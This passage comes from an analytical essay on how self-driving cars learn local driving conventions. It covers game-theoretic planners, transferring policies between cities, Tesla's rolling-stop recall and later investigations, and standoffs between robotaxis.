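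Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to such labels in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*. They consider it unfair to judge a driver's ethics from driving data, because how someone drives depends heavily on how urgent the trip is. They would rather count how often a driver violates others' right of way. This avoids guessing at motives but requires defining who has the right of way, which is the difficult part at an uncontrolled crossing.

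Peters and colleagues' robot estimates which equilibrium the other players are following. It solves the game from 50 random starting points to collect candidate equilibria. At each step, it predicts everyone's next position under each candidate, gives more weight to candidates whose predictions were accurate, and follows its own part in the most likely one. In 100 simulations with three players, the robot and both simulated people did better on their own objectives than when the robot picked an equilibrium at random. Updating one candidate took about 2 milliseconds. With five players, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, which is far too long for a crossing.

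The method assumes that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium and that the robot only has to discover it. If they are waiting for the robot to show its intention, they may not have agreed on one yet. However, the candidate equilibria can start with unequal weights, so a designer could use local recordings to favour the usual order and have the robot adjust the weights during the encounter.

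### Few tests with live drivers

Peters and colleagues simulated the people in their experiments and left a study with real people to future work. Chen and colleagues tested only against recordings. Testing without live human drivers seems typical. Lin and Tian's survey covers game-theoretic driving from highways to racing. Its account of unsignalized intersections reports high success rates in simulation but mentions no test with a live human driver. Its section on roundabouts describes one study that compared a car's decisions with those of human drivers in similar simulations, and another that ran its planner in real time on actual hardware. The survey nevertheless describes such systems for roundabouts and intersections as "progressing toward maturity", which is hard to justify without trials among people.

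*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner making left turns across the path of a car the paper calls human-driven. In one example, the planner slowed to about 2 metres per second and turned after the other car had cleared the crossing. In another, it turned first. Examples like these can show that a planner is able to yield or go first, but it would take many encounters with ordinary drivers to show that it does what they expect.

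There is good reason to expect drivers to behave differently from what game-theoretic models predict. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* criticises these models for treating people as rational maximisers of their own utility. Khakpour and colleagues anticipate this kind of criticism by using the equilibrium only to compute how conflicts end, without claiming that drivers solve games. That is reasonable for simulating traffic, but a car that relies on the computed answer to enter a crossing needs it to be right about the particular driver in front of it. Such answers can be badly wrong, as when Shapira and Azaria's first program did far worse with real people than its model predicted.

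## Moving a driving policy from Boston to Singapore

A policy trained on recordings from one city may keep that city's driving habits in another. Companies usually deal with this by collecting new recordings wherever they expand, which is slow and expensive. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that collection in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. They used a method called NOMAD to move a policy from Boston to Singapore with a map of Singapore, its speed limits and its traffic density, but no examples of how people drive there.

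### How driving differs between cities

Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore. The nuPlan recordings, which cover Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, show other differences between cities. *NuPlan* (2021), the paper that introduced the recordings, mentions double-parked cars in Boston and crowded pick-up points at Las Vegas casinos. Street layouts differ too. In about 120 hours of driving from each city, *What Did I Learn?* (2025) counted 508 situations at roundabouts in Singapore and 219 in Boston.

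Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured how driving differs between cities. They simulated each city's traffic with the IDM car-following formula and searched for the settings that brought the simulated cars closest to the real cars' recorded positions. The table shows four of these settings. The last column, calculated from the first two, is the distance a driver would try to keep from the car ahead at 5 metres per second.

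| City | Minimum gap (m) | Time gap (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Maximum braking (m/s²) | Gap at 5 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that Boston drivers are more aggressive than Pittsburgh drivers because they leave smaller gaps. The recorded gaps and the fitted minimum gap are both smaller in Boston. But the fitted time gap is longer there, and above walking pace it matters more than the minimum gap, so the simulated Boston drivers would follow at a greater distance. The cities seem to differ, but a single scale from passive to aggressive doesn't capture the difference. Drivers also vary within a city. When the researchers fitted each recording separately and grouped the results,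 16 groups worked best, far more than the number of cities.

None of these settings specifies who goes first when two paths cross. The best-known local custom for this is the Pittsburgh left. When a light turns green, the first driver waiting to turn left goes before the oncoming traffic, although the law gives priority to the cars going straight. The Los Angeles Times' *Could the ‘Pittsburgh left’ help Argo AI win the self-driving car race?* (2021) calls it "technically illegal but widespread". It happens at traffic lights, but two facing drivers who both have a plain green light still need a rule or a custom to decide who goes first.

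Accounts of the custom differ on who starts it. In the Los Angeles Times' version, the turning driver veers left immediately. In Pittwire's *6 laws every Pennsylvania newbie needs to know* (2025), a guide for newcomers to the University of Pittsburgh, the driver going straight lets the turning driver go first as a courtesy. If local drivers wait for that courtesy, a car from Boston that is going straight can go first, as the law allows. If they don't wait, it may meet one in the middle of the intersection. Pittwire warns that the custom can cause problems for unsuspecting drivers and pedestrians.

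Bryan Salesky, who ran the self-driving company Argo AI, told the Los Angeles Times that a robot car had to be aware of such habits to fit in with other traffic. But Uber's test cars in Pittsburgh were aware of the left turns and did not make them, a company employee told Digital Trends. Waymo now has to choose whether its cars will make them. Its cars were on Pittsburgh's streets by September 2026, though the state had not yet allowed them to run without a person behind the wheel, according to WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026).

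### How NOMAD adapts a policy

NOMAD starts with behavioural cloning. Wang and colleagues trained a policy to predict what Boston drivers did in 3,200 nuPlan scenes of nine seconds each, or eight hours in total. The policy's inputs are the car's speed and goal, nearby vehicles, and the surrounding lanes and road edges. The policy has no memory of earlier moments.

The researchers then built a simulator from the map of Singapore. For each of 3,200 map segments, a program generated eight traffic scenes. It drew a traffic density at random from a range typical of the city, placed the corresponding number of vehicles on the lanes, and gave the moving ones speeds that averaged 85% of the local limit. It then followed the lanes ahead of each moving vehicle to choose a destination, typically about nine seconds' drive away. The policy controlled how the vehicles drove from their starting positions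 to their destinations.

The last stage trained the Boston policy by self-play in these 25,600 scenes. A car gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 each for colliding and for leaving the road. A KL penalty, like that of Cornelisse and colleagues, kept the policy close to the original Boston policy, which served as the human anchor. Training took a billion steps, or 72 hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

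The method needed no human demonstrations from Singapore, but the experiment did use some information from recordings made there. The researchers estimated the traffic density from the Singapore training scenes. Their map had no speed limits, so for each segment they used the highest starting speed of any recorded vehicle. A company could get the density from traffic sensors and the speed limits from road signs. The density doesn't have to be exact, since moderate errors barely changed the results, though large ones clearly lowered the success rate.

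### What improved in Singapore

Wang and colleagues tested the policies in 800 other recorded scenes from Singapore, with the policy driving every moving vehicle. A car succeeded if it came within 2 metres of its goal in nine seconds.

| Policy | Success rate | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Boston policy, not adapted | 42% | 0.679 |
| Policy cloned from Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| Self-play on the Singapore map, no human anchor | about 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
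| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded moves of Singapore drivers | 88% | 0.806 |

The ranges for NOMAD cover versions saved at different points in training. Those with a success rate just over 90% had a realism score of about 0.765. The last row shows replays of the recorded drivers, whose movements the researchers had to round to the steps the policy can take. The rounding errors made some cars miss their goals, so this row doesn't measure human skill.

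Much of the improvement came from self-play making up for general weaknesses in the Boston policy, which succeeded in only 56% of scenes in Boston itself, rather than from adapting it to Singapore. But a policy trained by self-play in Boston did better in Singapore than the original and much worse than NOMAD, so the self-play had to take place on Singapore's map to get the full benefit.

From that map, the cars learned mainly to stay on the road. The failure rate fell from 57.7% to 7.7%. Of that 50-point drop, about 35 points came from scenes in which the car had left the road, and 14 from scenes in which it had run out of time. Failures in which a car collided but stayed on the road fell from 1.2% to 0.4%. In the realism score, the part that measures distance from the road edge and departures from the road rose from about 0.55 to over 0.87, while the part that measures interaction with other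 vehicles stayed roughly level. The match with human speeds and accelerations got worse.

Driving on the left explains only a little of the Boston policy's original difficulty in Singapore. When the researchers mirrored the Singapore scenes so that traffic kept right, the policy's success rate rose only from 42% to 44%. They attribute the remaining difficulty to other differences, such as lane widths, junction layouts and traffic density. NOMAD also brought comparable gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, two cities where traffic keeps right. For policies moved from Singapore to Boston, it cut the failure rate from 63.3% to 13.6%.

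### What the map leaves out

A lane map shows which way traffic flows, where lanes cross and how sharply a road bends, but not who goes first when two cars arrive together. NOMAD's reward has no term for priority either, so any habit of taking turns has to come from the anchor or develop in self-play.

The anchor learned its habits in Boston. Suppose Boston drivers tend to let the car on the right go first in a tie, which is also the rule in California. The penalty would pull the adapted policy towards the same habit in Singapore, whether or not people there share it. But the layout could work against the anchor, because traffic in Singapore keeps left, so the car on the left reaches the crossing point slightly earlier. Self-play might therefore produce either habit, or a mixture. Wang and colleagues don't report which car went first.

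The generated traffic also gave the cars little practice at taking turns. A typical training scene had four vehicles, and each was on average 124 metres from its nearest neighbour, compared with 27 metres in the recorded test scenes. Almost all the generated vehicles were moving at the start, whereas only half of the recorded ones were, so scenes with several cars stopped at a junction, waiting for one another to move, must have been rare.

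In one of the paper's examples, a policy cloned from Singapore drivers entered a Boston intersection without yielding and hit another car. After training with NOMAD, the policy drove all six cars it controlled to their goals without a collision. Wang and colleagues describe this as better yielding, but, as in Tartu, avoiding a collision doesn't show that the car with priority went first.

Unlike the GIGAFLOW researchers, Wang and colleagues tested cross-play between separately trained policies. They ran NOMAD five times with different random starts and paired the resulting policies in every combination. In the most successful version, cars reached their goals 94.3% of the time, both with copies of their own policy and with policies from other runs. This suggests that the runs had not developed badly clashing conventions, which the researchers credit to the shared human anchor. Another reason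 may be that close encounters were scarce, since a typical test scene had only three vehicles. Even if policies anchored to Boston drivers are compatible with one another, they could still be incompatible with drivers in Singapore.

The researchers came closer to testing that with human replay. NOMAD still beat the unadapted policy by a wide margin, but it succeeded less often than it did among copies of itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adapted cars had come to rely on others making room when they merged or yielded. Some of the drop would occur even if the conventions were the same, because replayed cars can't respond to other cars.

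They also trained a policy with the 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes, using cloning followed by self-play. It did only slightly better than NOMAD, which they take as evidence that practice on the map provides most of the benefit of local human data. That conclusion is fair for reaching goals and staying on the road, but the result is weak evidence about local customs, because a car can break them and still score well on both measures.

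Pittsburgh would be a more direct test. Wang and colleagues moved policies there from both Boston and Singapore, and *NuPlan* describes the city as having its own order of precedence for left turns. They could select the recordings in which an oncoming driver turned left first when the light turned green, and check whether the adapted policy waited. Nothing in the map would lead it to wait, and it would learn the custom in self-play only if the copies happened to develop it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture and social conventions are difficult to capture from a map.

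### Recordings, handbooks and data from many countries

AdaptiveDriver, the planner that Vasudevan and colleagues built, observes the vehicles around it for two seconds and assigns the scene to one of the 16 groups of driving styles. It then simulates how traffic with that style would respond to each of its possible plans and chooses the plan with the best result. The planner learns the styles from recordings, but these don't necessarily have to come from the city where it will drive. When trained on recordings from the other three cities, it scored 95.12 out of 100 in Singapore, compared with 95.20 when the training included Singapore. A simpler planner, which assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed, scored 94.15.

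This result is weaker evidence of local adaptation than it seems. The other cars in the test followed the IDM formula with the same fixed settings in every city, which removed most of the differences in driving style that the planner was designed to handle. The formula also makes a car respond only to the vehicle ahead, so it can describe tailgating but not a custom about who yields to cross traffic.

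A driver's handbook states who has priority. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system developed at Nvidia and several universities that uses the language model GPT-4 to consult a handbook. GPT-4 receives the car's plan and a description of anything unexpected, such as another driver honking. It picks one or two keywords, LLaDA finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 uses those paragraphs to revise the plan. In one example from the paper, a car in New York is about to turn right at a red light, and LLaDA finds the rule that the city doesn't allow it.

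To test LLaDA, Li and colleagues trained a planner on driving in Singapore and had it plan routes in Boston. With LLaDA's advice, the planner's average collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%, and its average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres. These changes are too small to show that the handbook helped. Most driving doesn't depend on a rule that differs between the two cities, so the averages would barely change even if LLaDA helped a lot at the few crossings where such a rule matters. The researchers also say the language model is too slow to run while the car is driving. And a handbook would be the wrong guide to the Pittsburgh left, because it describes the legal order rather than the customary one.

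The British company Wayve instead trains a single model on driving data from around the world (Wayve, 2025). After the company added 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, the model drove nearly as well in the United States as in Britain, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Training on data from Britain, the United States and Germany together also worked better in each country than training on local data alone. These are the company's own results, and they cover driving as a whole, including signs, motorway merging and turns across oncoming traffic.

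Wayve has since driven in more than 500 cities without tuning its model for each one, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor. But the training data came from over 70 countries, so even a city new to the model may follow customs recorded elsewhere in the same country. Wang and colleagues accept that broad training can be enough for cities similar to those in the data, but say cities with very different traffic still require local recordings.

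In a smaller experiment, *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) adjusted an existing planner using recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, then tested it on Singapore data. The planner's average sideways distance from the recorded path fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres. That is a large improvement for a city where traffic drives on the other side of the road, but the remaining error is still more than the width of a lane.

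Learning who goes first when two cars arrive almost together may take far less local data than learning to drive. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, the same was true of learning which side of the road to use. NOMAD could take the road layout from the map and add a small set of recorded Singapore encounters with near-simultaneous arrivals to its training objective. If drivers in Singapore follow a consistent custom, a few dozen such encounters might be enough to override the habit learned in Boston.

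## Tesla's rolling stops: when the human habit is illegal

Recordings of local drivers can teach a car habits that the law forbids. One is the rolling stop, in which a driver slows to about walking pace at a stop sign, sees nobody and carries on. Some Teslas did this from October 2020 until early 2022. Tesla had programmed it as a feature with its own list of conditions, so the cars had not learned it from self-play or recordings.

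### The 2022 recall

The feature was part of the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD Beta), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. It let a car go through a four-way stop without stopping if seven conditions were met. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), its filing with the federal regulator NHTSA, lists them. The driver had to have enabled the feature in the settings. The car had to be approaching a four-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h) and have a good enough view. It had to detect no relevant moving cars near the intersection, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

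The condition about other traffic covers only moving cars. Read literally, it would have let a Tesla roll through while another driver waited at a stop line, even if that driver had arrived first. The filing doesn't define "relevant", so other parts of the software may have prevented this.

Tesla advertised rolling stops as part of a driving profile called Assertive, which also followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often, according to CarExpert's *US authority issues recall for Tesla's rolling stop feature*. Tesla released the feature to a small group of testers on 20 October 2020. By January 2022 the software was on 53,822 cars, though the recall filing doesn't give the number of drivers who had switched the feature on.

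Tesla met with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop feature, and decided on a recall on 20 January. The remedy was a software update, due in early February, that disabled the feature. Tesla's support page *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* says the company issued the recall "proactively", which is hard to reconcile with a decision made the day after the second meeting. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Recalls 'Full Self-Driving' Because Vehicles Can Roll Through Stop Signs* also notes this sequence.

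Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reported. The feature allowed nearly three times that speed, according to the recall filing. Tesla also conceded in the filing that entering a four-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of a collision, although it knew of no crashes or injuries.

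That record is hard to interpret because Tesla didn't publish the number of rolling stops its cars had made. By a standard rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *N* attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *N*. So even after a million rolling stops without a crash, the true rate could be as high as about three crashes per million.

### "Local traffic laws or customs"

A year later, stop signs were part of a much larger recall. On 25 January 2023, NHTSA asked Tesla for a recall because it had concerns about how FSD Beta handled stop signs, late yellow lights and changes in the speed limit, and about it driving straight on from turn-only lanes. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) covers 362,758 cars. The company agreed to the recall on 7 February "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related,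 and knew of no injuries or deaths.

The filing describes the problem at stop signs as the "perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", particularly when the intersection is clear. This could mean that the cars stopped for too short a time or for too long. *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023), an Associated Press report, gives NHTSA's plainer description, which is that the cars could fail to come to a complete stop. The agency had found the four problems in its own tests. Tesla had by then removed the rolling-stop feature, and its filing gives no cause for the new defect.

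According to the filing, the cars' manoeuvres could infringe "local traffic laws or customs". Law and custom can conflict at an empty four-way stop, where the law requires a full stop but some drivers habitually roll through. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she slows without stopping on empty streets. NHTSA judged the cars by the law, saying its tests had shown an unreasonable risk "based on insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws".

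Musk objected to calling a software update a recall. Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that an update could fix all the problems, because Tesla relies on cameras, which "can miss a lot of things". His doubt applies to a car that fails to see a stop sign, but engineers can remove a programmed rolling stop with an update, as Tesla did in 2022.

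### Stop signs in 2025 and 2026

On 16 October 2025, Tesla reintroduced a driving profile called Mad Max, which it said would drive faster and change lanes more often than its other profiles. Within a day, people had posted videos of cars in this mode speeding and rolling through stop signs, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* argues that the software was breaking the law deliberately, because Tesla's cameras can read stop signs, but a camera that can usually read them may still miss one. A few videos can't establish how often the cars rolled through stop signs.

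Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reported that NHTSA had asked Tesla for information about the mode and said the human behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law. The agency's main investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), had begun nine days before the mode's release. It covers about 2.88 million cars and opened with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concern red lights or driving into oncoming lanes.

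Rolling stops are peripheral to this investigation. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla in December, NHTSA asks how the company's traffic light and stop sign feature works. For each crash, it also asks for a timeline that includes when the car stopped completely or started moving again. But stop sign violations aren't among those the letter names.

A fatal crash in New Jersey shows why missed signs and rolling stops should be considered separately. On 6 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, killing the Honda's 82-year-old driver, Stephen Field. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was on. It isn't clear whether the system was FSD or the simpler Autopilot. All four people in the Tesla were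 injured, which suggests a speed well above 5.6 mph. If so, the car probably didn't slow for the sign at all, and the crash is poor evidence about the risk of rolling stops.

Other drivers describe almost the opposite. In CleanTechnica's *What Tesla Full Self Driving V14 Still Can't Do* (2026), one owner reports that the car stops completely at stop signs, then waits about 1.5 seconds or sets off as soon as the last passing car has gone. If the crossing is clear, the owner usually presses the accelerator to skip the pause. Teslarati reported that users of an earlier V14 release complained that the car stopped, inched forward and then stuttered before going. The behaviour may depend on the release and the driving profile.

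The next version, FSD V15, reached early users in November 2026. Nedelea writes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that V15 learns from the routes other Tesla drivers take at the start and end of a trip. Tesla says drivers now make critical interventions 25 times less often, but it hasn't given the baseline.

NHTSA can't hold a driver responsible as easily when a car drives itself. In October 2026 it began reviewing a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026), which alleges that Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis speed past schools. Many people do this too, but few would want a robotaxi to copy them.

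### Should a car copy the habit?

One argument for rolling stops is that other drivers expect them, but neither of Tesla's recall filings includes a figure for how often people stop completely. Any such figure would depend on what counts as a stop, since a car moving at 2 mph looks nearly stationary from the pavement. It would also have to separate empty intersections from busy ones, where drivers often have to stop anyway.

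If most drivers roll through stop signs, a car that stops fully may surprise the driver behind it, as Google's early cars may have done by braking unexpectedly. A car that rolls when people expect it to might also help traffic take turns faster at a busy four-way stop.

However, Tesla's conditions removed most of these benefits. The feature worked only when the car detected no relevant moving cars nearby. If a car close behind counted as relevant, the Tesla stopped when rolling might have prevented a rear-end collision. With no relevant moving cars nearby, there was also little turn-taking to make smoother.

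The only remaining benefit was a small saving of time. If a car brakes and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, slowing from 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second) to zero and speeding up again takes 2.5 seconds. Rolling over the same 3 metres or so at a steady 5.6 mph takes 1.25 seconds, so the driver saves 1.25 seconds, or 2.75 if a full stop would have included the 1.5-second pause.

In *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, the 4brad blogger Brad Templeton calls the agency's intervention "probably a terrible idea" because it forbids rolling even at empty intersections. A rolling stop harms nobody if the intersection really is empty, and the feature's speed limit also gives his view some support. At 2.5 metres per second, a car that brakes hard needs only about half a metre to stop once the brakes engage.

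But there may be someone the car has not detected. Those 2.75 seconds would have given it more time to look, and a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers about 14 metres in that time. Someone hidden behind a parked van when the car begins its rolling stop could be in front of it moments later. Pedestrians and cyclists bear most of this risk, while the driver gets the benefit.

Cars that share software also repeat the same mistakes. If each of the 53,822 cars made one rolling stop a day, they would make about 20 million a year. If they overlooked one pedestrian per million rolling stops, a rate invented for illustration, they would overlook about 20 people a year. Equally careful human drivers making as many rolling stops would overlook just as many people, but for many different reasons, whereas the fleet might fail repeatedly in the same circumstances, such as when a child stands beside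 a hedge. But one update can correct every car, and Tesla planned to begin sending its update within about two weeks of deciding on the recall.

The legal objection holds even if rolling stops are safe. A person who rolls through a stop sign breaks the law once and may get a ticket, while a company that programs its cars to do it decides in advance to break the law millions of times. If rolling through certain intersections is safe, the authorities could replace the stop signs there with yield signs, which would also benefit human drivers.

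### Coordinating habits and time-saving habits

Rolling through an empty crossing isn't a convention in the sense used by Lewis or by Lerer and Peysakhovich, because it saves a lone driver the same amount of time whatever other drivers usually do. Creeping forward to claim a turn, by contrast, works only if another driver sees and understands it.

A designer can therefore ask whether a habit would still be useful if nobody else were there. The answer doesn't always match the law, as the table shows.

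| Habit | Useful with nobody else there? | Legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Creeping forward after a full stop to claim a turn | No | Yes |
| Turning left ahead of oncoming traffic (the Pittsburgh left) | No | No |
| Setting off immediately after a full stop | Yes | Yes |
| Rolling through an empty crossing | Yes | No |

The Pittsburgh left is a harder case than the rolling stop. A car that refuses to take part in it may confuse other drivers, whereas a full stop at an empty intersection only delays the passenger by a second or two.

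Some behaviour belongs to both kinds. The drivers who kept rolling past Google's waiting car in 2009 were saving time and also claiming the turn. A self-driving car can usually claim its turn without rolling through, by stopping and then creeping forward.

### Separating the two in training

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict what human drivers did, regardless of why they did it, so the policy learns illegal habits along with useful ones. If 80% of recorded drivers roll through empty crossings, the best prediction is an 80% chance of rolling. The recordings don't label rolling as a shortcut or creeping as a signal to other drivers.

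Adding a penalty for rolling helps, but it doesn't eliminate the habit in self-play with a human anchor. Let *p* be the probability that the car rolls, *c* the points it loses for rolling and *λ* the weight on staying close to the anchor. If rolling has no other effect on the reward, the best policy satisfies

*c*/*λ* = 0.8/*p* − 0.2/(1 − *p*)

With *λ* at 0.075, the value Cornelisse and colleagues used, and no penalty for rolling, the car rolls 80% of the time, as often as the anchor does. A penalty of 0.1 points reduces this to 47%. A penalty of 1 point, the same as for a crash, reduces it to 6%, and 10 points reduces it to 0.6%. The rate never reaches zero, because the divergence would then be infinite.

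A hard constraint does rule out rolling stops. Before each movement, the software can discard every option that would take the car over the stop line before it has fully stopped. The software must keep track of whether the car has already stopped, so a policy without memory needs that fact as an input. The designer must also delete the forbidden moves from the anchor's predictions and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. Once the car has stopped, the constraint no longer applies, so the car can creep forward as people do.

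The constraint works only if the car detects the sign or has it on its map. It also needs an exception for when a police officer waves the car through and a definition of how long a stop must last.

The other approach is to train only on recordings in which the driver stopped completely, but this can discard much of what the car needs to learn. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 700 of 1,000 recorded crossings are empty and 300 have other traffic. If people stop completely at 5% of the empty crossings and 60% of the busy ones, the filter keeps 35 empty crossings and 180 busy ones. This discards 120 encounters that could have taught the car about taking turns. Other traffic is present in 84% of the remaining recordings, so the car gets little practice at setting off promptly when nobody is there.

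A narrower filter would remove only the seconds before each driver crosses the stop line, keeping the order in which the cars went and how they moved afterwards. The hard constraint would then determine how the car approaches the line, which the filtered recordings would no longer show.

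## Robotaxis that meet each other, and drivers who adapt to them

Recordings of human driving mostly show how people behave around other people. As robotaxi fleets grow, a self-driving car increasingly meets other robotaxis and people who are used to them, so the customs it was trained to follow may no longer be in use.

### The standoffs in Austin

In October 2026, three driverless taxis from three companies blocked one another in Austin, Texas, on a narrow street and not at an intersection. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news portal item based on a video and on what the person who filmed it said. Parked cars lined both sides of the street. A Waymo met a box-shaped vehicle from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab also became involved. The Waymo kept edging forward without giving way. The Cybercab tried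 to reverse to make room, but after several moves back and forth the cars were still stuck.

The item doesn't mention how long this lasted or how it ended, and it quotes none of the companies. It attributes the problem to the three programs having no way to negotiate priority. That is plausible, but a video can't establish it. A car that presses on and a car that backs away are following compatible strategies, so the Cybercab may just have run out of room. Nothing in the account suggests that any of the three had learned its behaviour in self-play.

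Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, describes another standoff in Austin about a week later. Chase Dowling, a passenger in the Cybercab, said that a Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab. The Cybercab couldn't back away because a second Waymo had come up behind it. If Dowling's account is right, this standoff began with an ordinary driving error, because no Texas convention puts a car in the oncoming lane there.

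Cars from a single company can also get stuck. In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a steep residential street in San Francisco. Two of them touched while the third waited, and a Waymo employee had to clear the scene manually, according to Carscoops. InsideEVs reports that none of the cars seemed to have passengers. They presumably ran the same software, so differences between companies can't fully explain such standoffs.

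Encounters between robotaxis should grow faster than the fleets. If two companies both double their fleets in a city, encounters between their cars roughly quadruple. Waymo has about 250 cars in Austin, according to 凤凰网, and Tesla's robotaxi service had passed 1,000 vehicles across Texas by late October.

### Why cars that cope with people may fail with each other

In *First Robotaxi Triell*, a blog post about the October video, Herger (2026) points out that companies trained these cars to handle erratic human drivers, but robotaxis are erratic in a different way. Unlike robotaxis, people adapt to whatever the car does.

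Suppose two companies each build a robotaxi that always goes first through a narrow gap. A person who meets either car sees it coming and waits. Each car therefore scores 2 in the two-car game whenever it meets a person, and both companies may conclude that their cars cooperate well. When the two cars meet, both go. At walking pace they can brake in time, but they end up nose to nose. Two cars that always wait also get stuck, because each waits for the other, whereas a person would go ahead of either one. Tests with people would not reveal either problem, because the person does the coordinating.

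The cars may also perceive the same street differently. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and Zoox also use radar and a laser-based sensor (The Texas Tribune, 2026). One car might therefore judge a gap wide enough when another doesn't.

Cars with identical software can also get stuck if they always respond to a blockage in the same way. Suppose two cars each wait five seconds and then reverse. Both then find the road clear and drive forward again, so they block each other as before. Adding randomness would solve this. If each car independently moves forward with probability one half and otherwise holds back, exactly one moves in half of all rounds, so the standoff lasts two rounds on average. Randomizing works far better here than in the original two-car game because, at walking pace and with working brakes, the cars lose only a few seconds if both move at once.

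Training with varied partners, as GIGAFLOW does, would help only if the partners also vary in how they break ties.

### An experiment on taking turns

Automation can also change how people treat each other. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested this with a problem much like the one in Austin. They recruited 300 people online in the United States and put them in pairs. Each person drove a real robot car about 6.5 cm long over the internet, using the view from its camera. Each pair's cars drove towards each other from opposite ends of a one-lane road. A driver could swerve off the road to let the other pass, but this cut their own car's speed by 75%.

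Each pair played ten rounds. A driver's bonus for a round started at $1.50 and fell steadily to zero over 30 seconds, so giving way cost money. A driver who crashed earned no bonus for that round.

The researchers compared four kinds of car. The first, a manual car, only warned its driver of an obstacle. The second also braked automatically, once, at a fixed distance. The third steered itself off the road at the last moment if the driver kept going. The fourth braked first and then, if the driver still kept going, slowed sharply and steered away. Both drivers in a pair had the same kind of car and knew it. Half the pairs could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Each of the eight combinations of car and messaging had 15 pairs.

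Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds with manual cars, 48.6% with automatic braking and 4.7% with automatic steering. In most of these rounds, the drivers weren't taking turns. The table shows the share of rounds that were part of a sequence in which one driver gave way and then the other did.

| Assistance | Taking turns, no messages | Taking turns, with messages |
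|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The change in payoffs explains part of this. Let *b* be a driver's payoff on a clear road and *c* the amount lost by swerving. Over two rounds, drivers who take turns swerving each get *b* + (*b* − *c*), which is more than the 2(*b* − *c*) they each get if both always swerve. In a manual car, going straight on is risky because both drivers get nothing if neither swerves. Automatic steering replaces that zero with *b* − *c**, where *c** is the amount lost when the car swerves automatically. If *c** is no larger than *c*, going straight on is at least as good as swerving, whatever the other driver does.

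In the fourth kind of car, the researchers made the automatic swerve cost more than a manual one, so that giving way made sense again. Drivers gave way about as often as with braking alone, but they rarely took turns, even when they could send messages. They used messages 17.7% of the time, compared with 42.3% in manual cars. Shirado and colleagues conclude that people stop treating the encounter as a shared problem when a machine can solve it for them. The payoffs alone don't explain this result, though it comes from only 30 pairs.

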